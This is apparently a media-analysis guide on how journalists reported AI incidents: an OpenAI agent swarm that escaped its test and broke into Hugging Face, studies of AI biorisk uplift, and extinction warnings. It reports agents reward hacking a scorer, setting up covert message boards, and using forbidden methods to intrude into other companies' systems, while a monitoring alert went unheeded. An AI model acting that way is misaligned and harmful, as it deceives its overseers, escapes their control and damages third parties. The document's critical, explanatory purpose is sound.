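| May | Agents in training runs start leaving messages for one another and reach the internet |
| 26 June | Agents in a test take control of an internal service that many runs share |
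| 4–5 July | The service fails under the traffic, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects an intrusion into its own systems and makes the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

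The break-in therefore lasted about three days. Wijk and colleagues focused on 7 to 13 July, and their figures of 1,200 and 700 cover only that week. They did not examine the message boards in May or the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems.

Olson wrote in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that the attacks on Hugging Face ran "from May to late July". Agents used Hugging Face accounts without permission in May, but OpenAI found no evidence connecting that with the July attack. Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* described agents organising themselves over three months to break into Hugging Face, which presents a series of separate runs as a single plan. The agents in May were trying to find missing files for unrelated tasks, and nothing in either report suggests that they were preparing an attack.

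### How the headlines compared

The first headlines correctly attributed the account of the breach to the companies involved. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* named the responsible company, the victim and the source of the information. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) did the same, but it mentioned only one model when OpenAI had blamed a combination of models.

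Neither headline mentions that the agents were being tested, but the omission does little harm here. The blackmail happened entirely within a test, but at Hugging Face the agents broke into real systems that the company was using to serve its customers and took private code and data. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. The article should explain the test, but leaving it out of the headline doesn't mislead readers.

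When the reports came out in August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the people responsible. OpenAI's account supports the headline. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but the staff member on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios also wrote that OpenAI had "failed to act" on several signs, which is a little too broad. The company took the affected service offline on 5 July and blocked the weaknesses it had found, although it restarted the tests two days later.

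A columnist who writes about persuasion argued in Mint that the coverage is publicity, advertising the power of AI just as the companies prepare to sell shares to the public. He quoted a headline in which 700 OpenAI agents "escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face's servers". The motive is plausible, and reporters should keep it in mind. But he also claimed that the people shaping the story avoid blaming any particular company, although the headline he quoted named OpenAI. Hugging Face, the target of the attack, was also the first to disclose it.

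*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how the companies edited their early statements after publication. One edit toned down a claim about answer keys. OpenAI later clarified that incidents involving AISI and the security firm Irregular were separate. The article argues that such changes don't show that the reporting failed, as long as they are dated and explained. Newspapers that had repeated the original statements still had to notice the edits and correct their own stories.

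### Patel's "agent civilizations"

The most widely discussed retelling was *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026), an essay by Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast is popular in the technology industry. Patel spent three days with the two reports, which together run to about 130 pages, and promised to tell the whole story "in plain English". The essay spread quickly after he published it on 29 August.

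Patel divided the events into the rise and fall of three secret "civilizations". The first developed during training and ended when the shared service failed in early July. The second broke into Hugging Face. The third took over part of OpenAI's systems. He compared the agent that started the July message board to Philip of Macedon, and the one that took over as coordinator to Alexander the Great. He described agents as becoming "giddy with excitement", forming a "conspiracy" and dying.

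The essay covers several things that short news stories left out, including the events in May and the intrusion into OpenAI, which Wijk and colleagues had not investigated. It explains that the agents looked for a way out because OpenAI had accidentally given a persistent model impossible tasks. It also explains why the behaviour returned after OpenAI shut down the first message board. The research model had trained while that board existed, and using the board had helped it score well. One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* recommended the essay as "excellent".

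Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, called Patel's account "more hyperbole than plain English". She noted that neither report uses the word "civilizations", and that Patel had read the agents' written reasoning as a human drama although nothing shows that they felt emotion or understood death. OpenAI explained the behaviour more plainly as reward hacking, extreme persistence and unauthorised communication. Olson's main complaint was that a story about conspiring agents makes it easy to forget that a company had failed to use proper safeguards and had spotted warning signs months earlier without acting on them.

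The neuroscientist Anil Seth went through the essay phrase by phrase in a post that Marcus (2026) reprinted in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth also wrote that talk of agents dying could encourage demands for AI rights, and that readers might misunderstand why the agents acted as they did.

Patel's word "sacrificed" shows how that can happen, because it leads readers to imagine a much greater loss than these agents faced. Some agents did take risks that could make them fail their own tasks while giving the others useful information, which Wijk and colleagues call "self-risking experiments". But agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little of their computing budget left. One recruiter reminded an agent that it had already seen the answer illegitimately and so, according to the agents' own theory of how the scorer worked, had no score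 to lose.

Olson's complaint about responsibility is less convincing as a description of the essay, because Patel does include the human failures. Patel wrote that AI training is "kinda sloppy", that OpenAI had failed to notice a secret communication network and that the company seemed to have "gotten lazy" about its scorer. Readers may find these failures harder to remember than the essay's reference to Alexander the Great.

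Seth wrote instead that agents do what their code tells them to do, just as water runs down a slope, but this is also misleading. No programmer wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face, and the agents' instructions ruled out the methods they used. The behaviour came from training, which had rewarded similar tricks. Readers who picture software following its code will wrongly assume that a line of code was faulty.

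### The case for telling it this way

*Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (Wright, 2026) quotes at length from an addendum in which Patel answered his critics. Patel wrote that if he met an alien species that formed a secret channel, organised hierarchies and pursued shared goals, he would not hesitate to call it a civilization. He saw no value in avoiding words such as intention and collaboration for behaviour that is "impossible to make sense of" without them. Olson quotes the same sentence with "difficult" in place of "impossible", which makes the claim easier to defend.

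Other defenders were more worried about readers who expect too little. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) quotes Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, who warned of "insufficient anthropomorphism". He argued that people who think of these systems only as tools will imagine them as more passive and less capable than they are. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon made a similar argument. *Now they’re saying the AIs built ‘secret civilizations’* (The Blaze, 2026) reports that he called "agent civilization" an apt term because the agents had developed technology together and traded with one another. Readers of his opinion should know that he works for the company that caused the incident.

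The essay's best defence is that it helps readers predict what such systems might do. Suppose an engineer has just shut down the agents' message board. Someone who knows that the agents divide up work, share discoveries and keep pursuing a passing score will expect them to look for another channel, while someone who has heard only about a "software fault" will assume that the shutdown solved the problem. OpenAI's staff were in roughly this position in early July, when the people in charge did not recognise what the message board meant.

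Wijk and colleagues' findings support much of this. The coordinating agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received tasks that traced back to it. The agents developed signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another, though their coordination sometimes failed.

But this defence covers only some of Patel's words. "Coordinated", "assigned" and "concealed" describe behaviour that investigators can check in the records. "Giddy" and "died" don't help readers predict what the agents will do next. "Civilization" suggests a culture that lasts for generations, whereas the group that attacked Hugging Face was active for less than a week. Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who has advised the White House on AI, made roughly the right distinction when he told everyone to read the essay for its timeline but objected to its language.

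One Useful Thing covered the same events without references to civilizations or Macedonian kings and was still easy to follow, although even it said the agents became "obsessed" with the scorer.

The dramatic version misled at least one person. *Why AI Isn't Conscious* is by a writer with no background in technology, who came away from Patel's essay believing that the agents were sentient and later resented it. The piece also objects to a New York Times article of 3 September in which Kevin Roose wrote that the agents understood "they were doing something wrong". This objection is weaker, because Roose's statement is close to what the investigators found in the agents' written reasoning. A reporter can defend the statement by describing what the agents wrote.

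Details also went missing when people repeated second-hand accounts. On 30 August, the historian Bregman (2026) posted a numbered summary that follows the same three-part story. He wrote that the agents faked their work to fool a grader that "didn't actually exist". As Patel had explained, the automated grader did exist, but it had no check for cheating. Bregman's readers could conclude that the agents were deluded and had imagined the whole scoring system, when they were only mistaken about one feature of it.

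### Two opposite errors

The drone and blackmail headlines presented imagined or staged events as if they had happened to real people. Since the Hugging Face incident, the opposite error, dismissing a real event as a test, has become at least as important. Reporters who have learned to ask "was this only a test?" may make this error when they hear that the agents were taking one.

OpenAI's statements make it easy to treat the incident as only a test. The company stressed that the models were running without the usual safeguards, in settings unlike its products, and that the main model was never intended for release. These details help ChatGPT users judge the risk from ChatGPT, but they have no bearing on whether Hugging Face suffered a break-in. The test was artificial, but once its boundary failed, the agents were acting on other people's computers.

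The two errors can appear in the same paragraph. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, Hedges introduced an interview by saying the swarm had "developed its own goals rather than those assigned to it". In fact, the agents were trying to get a passing score on the test OpenAI had given them, by methods OpenAI had forbidden. Hedges also said the swarm "tried to invade" part of the real web, which understates the event, because the agents succeeded.

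Commentators can also confuse the event with forecasts about where it might lead. Cotra, writing for herself in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, an interview published by Mounk, the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan called human extinction by AI "a made-up risk". A reporter can quote either opinion, but neither changes the facts of the break-in between 11 and 13 July.

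A single sentence can avoid both errors by saying where the agents were supposed to be and what they reached: "AI agents that OpenAI was testing with safeguards off got out of the test and broke into another company's systems."

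## How is the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons reported?

No one is known to have carried out a biological attack with the help of AI, so reporters have no incident like the Hugging Face break-in to investigate. They write instead about tests of what models know, experiments with volunteers and warnings from companies. Some of the evidence is secret.

### Three distinctions a story has to keep

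A model may correctly explain a laboratory procedure to someone who then can't carry it out, and someone who can carry it out may not want to do harm. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and medicine every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare.

Reporters also have to separate what AI adds from what is already online. Early sceptics argued that chatbots could only repeat what a search engine would find. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, told Transformer that getting one combined answer is very different from finding the pieces yourself. An uplift study can test which view is right.

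Finally, accurate reporting distinguishes a precaution from a finding. Anthropic added extra safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies did the same in 2025 because tests "could not rule out" that their models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Similarly, a water company may tell customers to boil their water while it waits for test results. A reporter who writes that the company has found contamination is wrong, even if the results later come back positive.

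### Early stories, 2022 to 2024

In March 2022, researchers at the small American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals and two European colleagues described an experiment with drug-discovery software that normally avoided toxic molecules. They had it look for toxic molecules instead, and it proposed 40,000 in under six hours. The Verge's headline was "AI suggested 40,000 new possible chemical weapons in just six hours". "Suggested" and "possible" were well chosen, because nobody had made the molecules. "New" was partly wrong, because the 40,000 included some known chemical weapons.

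Later retellings often use this experiment as an example of AI and biological weapons, but it involved only chemicals, which can't multiply and start an epidemic as a virus can. The software wasn't a chatbot, and the people using it were experts.

In 2023, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues gave students without scientific training an hour to find out whether chatbots could help them cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate pathogens and gave general advice on obtaining them. Science covered the exercise under the headline "Could chatbots help devise the next pandemic virus?" The exercise couldn't show whether they could, because no group of students tried the same task with a search engine and nobody tested the advice in a laboratory.

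In October 2023, RAND, an American research organisation, published an interim report that had no comparison group. The Guardian's headline was "AI chatbots could help plan bioweapon attacks, report finds". In January 2024, RAND published a second report that included a comparison. About a dozen teams had played attackers and written plans. Eight teams used a chatbot and the internet, and the rest used only the internet. Experts who scored the plans found no significant difference between the two groups, but a dozen teams are too few to detect a small effect, and the chatbots sometimes refused to answer. The two reports are compatible, since a chatbot can be helpful without adding anything measurable to a web search.

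OpenAI published its own study the same month. It recruited 50 experts with doctorates in biology and 50 students, gave them all internet access, and randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 as well. Participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and specialists marked the answers out of 10. Participants with GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy than those without it, by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 points among the students. OpenAI did not consider these differences statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain them.

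*GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, an item on DeepLearning.AI's website, described this as "negligible additional risk". The Verge's headline was *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*. Both went further than the study, which measured how well people answered questions on paper. It did not estimate the risk of an attack, and a small difference in scores does not show that the risk is small.

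The Verge noticed a footnote in which OpenAI described the advantage in total accuracy as statistically significant. OpenAI said this held only without the usual correction for testing many outcomes at once. A reporter could therefore cite the same document to support either "no effect" or "a significant effect". The most accurate short summary would have been that GPT-4 users scored slightly higher, but the study was too small to show whether GPT-4 was the reason.

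### A question test reported as laboratory work

In April 2025, SecureBio and its partners reported that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed most virology experts on their Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 difficult questions. Experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, while o3 scored 43.8%.

TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported the story first. It quoted a researcher describing the questions, so a careful reader could tell that the models had taken a written test. Another copy of the article, by Chow, was headlined *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. The words "in the Lab" made that headline false, because no model had done laboratory work. eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns* made the same mistake in its headline and again in its first sentence,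 which referred to "specialized laboratory tasks".

The error matters because people using a model don't always do as well as the model does alone. In February 2026, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, then at the AI company Scale AI, and colleagues published a study in which novices took tests like this one with a model's help. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a detailed article from May 2026, the novices scored 28% on the virology test, compared with 22% for experts and 55% to 61% for the latest models without a human. The novices therefore scored about half as high as the models alone, even though the test involved no lab work.

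### The randomised trial of February 2026

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on what novices can do in a laboratory. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that would normally block some answers.

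Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each in a real laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use. Three of the tasks used harmless materials to simulate the main steps in making a virus. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed all three core tasks. Afterwards, they used a statistical model to combine the evidence from all five tasks.

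| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Later estimate for the three core tasks | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| Later estimate for a typical single task | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

A ratio above 1 means that the AI group did better. Each interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well, and all of the intervals include 1, which would mean no difference between the groups. Two of the intervals have the same upper limit, 2.62, so a reporter working quickly could easily attach the wrong interval to a figure.

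The later estimates are higher than the simple count because the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The widest gap was in growing cells, which 69% managed with AI and 55% without. Even that gap narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

### "AI does not help" and "AI gives a 40% boost"

A reporter could draw either headline from this trial, and both would be wrong.

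A trial can fail to detect an effect that exists, so this result does not justify the headline "AI does not help." The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the core tasks were much harder than they expected. With only nine successes in total, one or two lucky participants could change the result. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled a novice's odds of finishing, a trial like theirs would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The headline also leaves out the signs that AI helped with individual tasks.

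The phrase "AI gives a 40% boost" reports the estimate of 1.42 without its uncertainty interval. If, for illustration, 20 in 100 novices could do a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 28 could do it with AI, but anything from 15 to 52 would fit the data. The phrase also omits that the estimate is for one typical task. Making a virus requires completing all the tasks, and one fewer novice did so in the AI group than in the group without AI. The researchers also designed this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had chosen beforehand.

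The trial did show that a very large effect is unlikely. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's own summary for general readers, explains this well. It says the data suggest "with some confidence" that AI had no large effect, but that measuring the exact effect would require a bigger sample. An accurate headline might be "Chatbots gave novices no clear advantage in 2025 virus-lab trial". The article could then add that a modest benefit is likely but unproven.

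### How the trial was covered

Hindustan Times gave the most useful account for general readers, although its headline about enabling bioterrorism was more alarming than the text. It reported that AI had provided "no significant uplift", gave the number of people who finished in each group, and explained that chatbots had often given plausible but wrong answers. It also said that both groups found YouTube the most useful resource. It left out the later estimates, which suggested that AI might have helped.

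The article called this the first randomised trial of its kind in a laboratory, but there had been small pilots, and Hong and colleagues claim only that theirs is the largest. It also reported a warning from Luca Righetti, one of the senior researchers, that nobody should dismiss the fact that some novices had managed to "synthesise a virus". Those novices had only completed separate steps, using a harmless virus in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped. More of them came from the group without AI, so their success is evidence about how hard the work is, not about AI.

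The American government's Los Alamos National Laboratory made the opposite mistake when it publicised one of the pilots. It announced that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors", but the pilot had ten participants and found no statistically significant difference. A newspaper that relied on the announcement would have reported a possible effect as a finding.

A headline can present the risk as settled before the article begins. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a possibility, but *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, a September Axios article (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), has a headline that treats the increase in danger as a given. The line beneath that headline expressed uncertainty, saying that safeguards are hard to build "when you don't know how some AI systems will act".

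### Why the trial can't settle the matter for newer models

The trial's participants used models from mid-2025. Righetti, writing for METR (2026), noted that four leading models came out during the trial. A story about the risk in late 2026 can cite the result as history or as a baseline, but not as a test of current models.

There is some evidence that newer models would do better. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks, focusing on a computer-based step that came before the hands-on work. The original paper had counted 56 of the 60 AI users who reached this step as choosing correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 then used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

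Rodriguez and colleagues found that the novices in the trial failed partly because the models gave them bad advice. Many people had assumed the cause was a lack of practical skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach. The researchers also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, but only another trial can show how many more novices would succeed with better advice. Active Site planned one for later in 2026.

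Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also from SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that we shouldn't rely on inexperience for protection, because the simplest route to causing harm needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, a story that reassures readers by saying "you can't learn this from a chatbot" is too complacent. SecureBio exists to reduce this kind of risk, so a reporter should also ask a virologist whose job isn't to reduce it. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* included one, Gustavo Palacios of Mount Sinai in New York, in a passage explaining that chatbots alone don't make such weapons easy to produce.

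The trial also left out trained biologists, who may gain more from AI than novices do. Hindustan Times reported Anthropic's finding that people with doctorates who used its models worked much faster and wrote better plans for complex virus experiments than those who had only the internet. All of the plans still contained errors that would have made them fail. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Soviet and American weapons programmes, told the newspaper that anyone who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. Novices are the least able to spot bad advice, so the trial's null result for them may not hold for experts.

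### Company thresholds

AI companies publish the levels of danger at which they require stronger safeguards. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give meaningful help to novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats. Its definition compares the model with the tools available in 2021, not with today's internet, which already includes other chatbots. A model could therefore be rated "High" while adding little to what people can get elsewhere.

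In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, as having "High" biological capability. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was acting as a precaution. Fortune's headline was "OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development". The words "has the ability" presented the precaution as a finding. A shorter and correct headline would have been "OpenAI adds bioweapon safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution".

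Hindustan Times accurately reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had increased "precautionary safety measures" because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background make biological weapons.

Anthropic's June 2026 statement is harder to summarise because it included a finding. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's higher threshold, for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

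The headline "Anthropic says its AI can help build bioweapons" would leave out that the safeguards were off and that the people it would help already had considerable resources. Many readers would imagine an amateur working alone. "Anthropic's new AI stays below bioweapons danger line" would be true of the higher threshold but would obscure the admission that the AI could help those better-resourced people. A fair story needs to include both the admission and the result for the higher threshold, and to say that Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided the result.

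Each company defines its own risk levels, so OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's higher threshold don't mark the same danger, even though the words sound like measurements. A reporter therefore can't use these levels to rank models from different companies.

### Evidence that readers can't see

On 29 April 2026, The New York Times published "A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons". Scientists had shared transcripts in which chatbots gave detailed answers about dangerous pathogens. The best-known case involved David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot before its release. He said it had described how to plan an attack, including steps he hadn't thought to ask about.

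According to a passage of the Times story reproduced in Armageddon Prose's *AI DIY Bioweapons, International Law, and the Problem of Attribution*, Relman asked the newspaper not to name the pathogen because naming it might inspire an attack. He would not name the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker.

Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* merged the reasons, saying that he had refused to name either for fear of inspiring someone. This made the company's commercial secrecy look like a safety measure. Unlike readers of the Times, Futurism's readers had no reason to ask why a company should be able to keep its name out of such a story.

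Futurism also called the instructions "viable", which nobody had established. LiFO's *Τα AI chatbots μπορούν να περιγράψουν πώς φτιάχνονται βιολογικά όπλα*, a Greek retelling, kept the experts' qualification that the chatbot's instructions in another transcript were not entirely accurate but might still help someone with relevant knowledge. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) used the modest word "advice" in its headline, and reported both the companies' reply that the answers reflected public information and experts' view that an attack would still take considerable expertise.

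The transcripts can show that safeguards failed, and a scientist who knows the subject can judge whether an answer is correct. But the people asking were specialists and there was no comparison group, so the transcripts can't establish that a novice would have succeeded or that the chatbot added much to what was already on the internet. Alex Sanderford of Anthropic told the Times that "plausible-sounding text" is different from what someone would need to act. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the distinction is sound.

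In July, the Wall Street Journal reported on real users' conversations with ChatGPT. According to Herald Corp's retelling, *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, specialists read the conversations and considered some of the answers accurate and simple enough for someone with high-school biology to follow. OpenAI had suspended the accounts but had not told American law enforcement. Although the conversations were real, the claim that a beginner could follow the answers was a prediction. The February trial is a good reason to be careful with that claim, because experts had expected far more novices to succeed than actually did.

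Reporters can't just ask for stronger proof. Hindustan Times explained that making a weapon's components to show what AI adds would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers at Microsoft designed thousands of altered genetic sequences on a computer to test DNA suppliers' checks, but didn't make any of them after a warning that others might see making them as developing weapons. A lack of public proof is therefore weak evidence that there is no danger, but reporters shouldn't treat it, or the secrecy, as evidence of danger either.

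An editor can still ask a specialist with no tie to the company or the source to read the withheld material in confidence and assess its accuracy. According to SFist, other researchers confirmed what Esvelt had found in his transcripts, which suggests that the Times did something similar. The editor can then tell readers what the story leaves out, who asked for the omission and why, and who has read the withheld material.

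Governments may be able to check more. In autumn 2026, Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported that the lab would have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab might give reporters a second opinion on the companies' secret results, but a story that quotes it should say that the companies could be paying for up to two-thirds of it.

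### How much detail to print

Biosecurity specialists use the term "information hazard" for true information that could help someone cause harm. Scientific editors have dealt with the question of whether to publish such information for longer than most newsrooms. In 2003, a group that included the editors of Science and Nature agreed that a journal should change or reject a paper if the likely harm of publishing it outweighed the benefit to society. In 2011, a US government advisory board asked two journals to print the conclusions of two virus studies without the methods. The board accepted revised versions the following year, after a long argument about whether other scientists needed the details to protect people.

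News editors have an easier decision, because their readers don't need to repeat the experiment. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American body, asks reporters in its code to balance the public's need for information against potential harm. For a story about AI and biology, that usually means leaving out the names of pathogens, the techniques, the suppliers and the wording that got past a chatbot's safeguards. Even public facts can be worth leaving out, because part of the worry about chatbots is that they can collect scattered information in one place.

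Hong and colleagues asked an advisory board of specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security to consider the risks before they published their trial. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board, and one of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by AI companies. A newspaper can get a similar review without the conflict of interest by asking an independent specialist to read the sensitive paragraphs before publication.

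A story can leave out dangerous details and still be specific. It can report how much training the user had, whether the safeguards were on, how accurate the answers were and how the company responded. The Herald Corp article named several agents and described what users had asked for. It could have left out those details and still reported that OpenAI closed the accounts and didn't tell the police.

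## How are superintelligence and human extinction reported?

The argument that a superintelligence could kill everybody is too old to be news by itself, so newspapers cover it when there is a new event to report, such as a signed letter, a book, a survey or a resignation. A reporter can then describe the event accurately, including the names and percentages, without examining the argument.

### A letter, a magazine cover and a book

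In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the statement was so short because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what form the threat might take or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told The New York Times that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message.

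The statement gave no probability or date for extinction and didn't explain how it would happen. A reporter could write that the signatories took the danger seriously, but not that they agreed on how large it was. The New York Times' headline, "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn", at least attributed the claim to industry leaders.

Critics responded mainly by questioning the signatories' motives. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, compared the warning to a fake monster in a Scooby-Doo cartoon, meant to distract people from what AI companies were already doing. John Mecklin, who edits the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, told Columbia Journalism Review that scientists differ significantly on whether machine superintelligence will ever happen and, if so, how long it might take. Mecklin's point was more important to include in a short news story about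 the statement than Bender's comparison.

TIME's issue of 12 June 2023 had "The End of Humanity" on the cover, with the question "How real is the risk?" in smaller type. The question was fair, but anyone glancing at a news-stand would have read only the headline.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, and Nate Soares, its president. They argue first that developers train AI systems instead of designing their behaviour, so developers can't choose precisely what a system will aim for. They then argue that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong aims would pursue them at people's expense, that people would lose the contest, and that nobody would get a second try. A reader can accept the first step and reject any of the others, so a fair reviewer who disagrees with the argument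 has to say which step they dispute.

Some reviews gave their verdict in the headline. New Scientist's was "No, AI isn't going to kill us all, despite what this new book says", and The Atlantic's was "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". The Atlantic's reviewer, Adam Becker, did engage with the book, objecting that it relied on assertion and analogy where it needed evidence. Sigal Samuel explained the disagreement more fully in Vox. She compared the book with Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI as a normal technology and argued that each side interprets the same evidence through its own assumptions. Readers of her review would learn what Yudkowsky and Soares think and why other informed people disagree.

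### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The biggest wave of extinction coverage so far began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

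The most widely repeated line was about what other people think. Coxon wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who choose sensible words for the press express fear in private. Reporters could ask insiders whether they believe this, but had no way to check whether the belief is correct.

Some insiders agreed almost at once that Coxon was right. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he replied, adding that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He considered the risk from existing models low. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe AI could cause extinction or something similarly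 bad. According to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), he added that more senior people tend to worry more.

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks agreed less than they appeared to. Coxon's "end of the decade" means about 2030, while Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. Coxon's thread gave no probability, and Marks included outcomes other than extinction. A reporter who wrote that Anthropic's head of alignment had confirmed a 10% chance of extinction by 2030 would be attributing to Hubinger a claim that nobody had made.

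The posts reached far more people than earlier resignations had. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post, put the first one at 169 million views after five days, compared with 6 million for Jan Leike's post when he left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint. *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* (2026), an article in the Austrian newspaper Kleine Zeitung, reported that 171 million people had read the message. But X counts views, and one person can view a post several times.

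Fortune alone ran at least three pieces within a week that were partly about the reaction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread when so many others hadn't. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, answered that the message was old but people had finally become scared enough to believe it. paddo credited the replies, because one man's claim is much harder to dismiss when his former colleagues endorse it under their own names. The timing probably mattered too, since OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and Anthropic and Meta had then acknowledged hacks by their own systems. Nobody has tested these explanations.

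Coxon told CNN that he had drafted the thread in advance and revised it with a friend, and Kleine Zeitung reported that he had asked about ten people to share it. According to paddo, sceptics found a Wall Street Journal exclusive published 18 minutes before the first post. People who leave a company with something to say often brief a reporter first, and such preparation has no bearing on whether the warning is right. But a report that says only that "a researcher's post went viral" leaves out part of how the story started.

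Reports differed on how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. He wrote that he had spent three years at "both OpenAI and Anthropic", which a hurried reader could take to mean a long stay at each. *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026), a sceptical newsletter, put his time at Anthropic at about six weeks, or a few months at most. Coxon told Axios that it was four months, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. That fits a Washington Post report, cited by Kleine Zeitung, that he joined in May. He also told Axios that he had left before any of his shares vested and that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. The second admission belongs in any story that quotes him calling the company irresponsible. He explained that he was concerned about what pressure to win the race would lead the company to do.

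### What became of "more than 10%"

Some outlets reported Hubinger's short post accurately. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, kept the "more than" and attributed the claim to a researcher. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reported that the figure was Hubinger's own and that Anthropic had not officially assigned any such probability.

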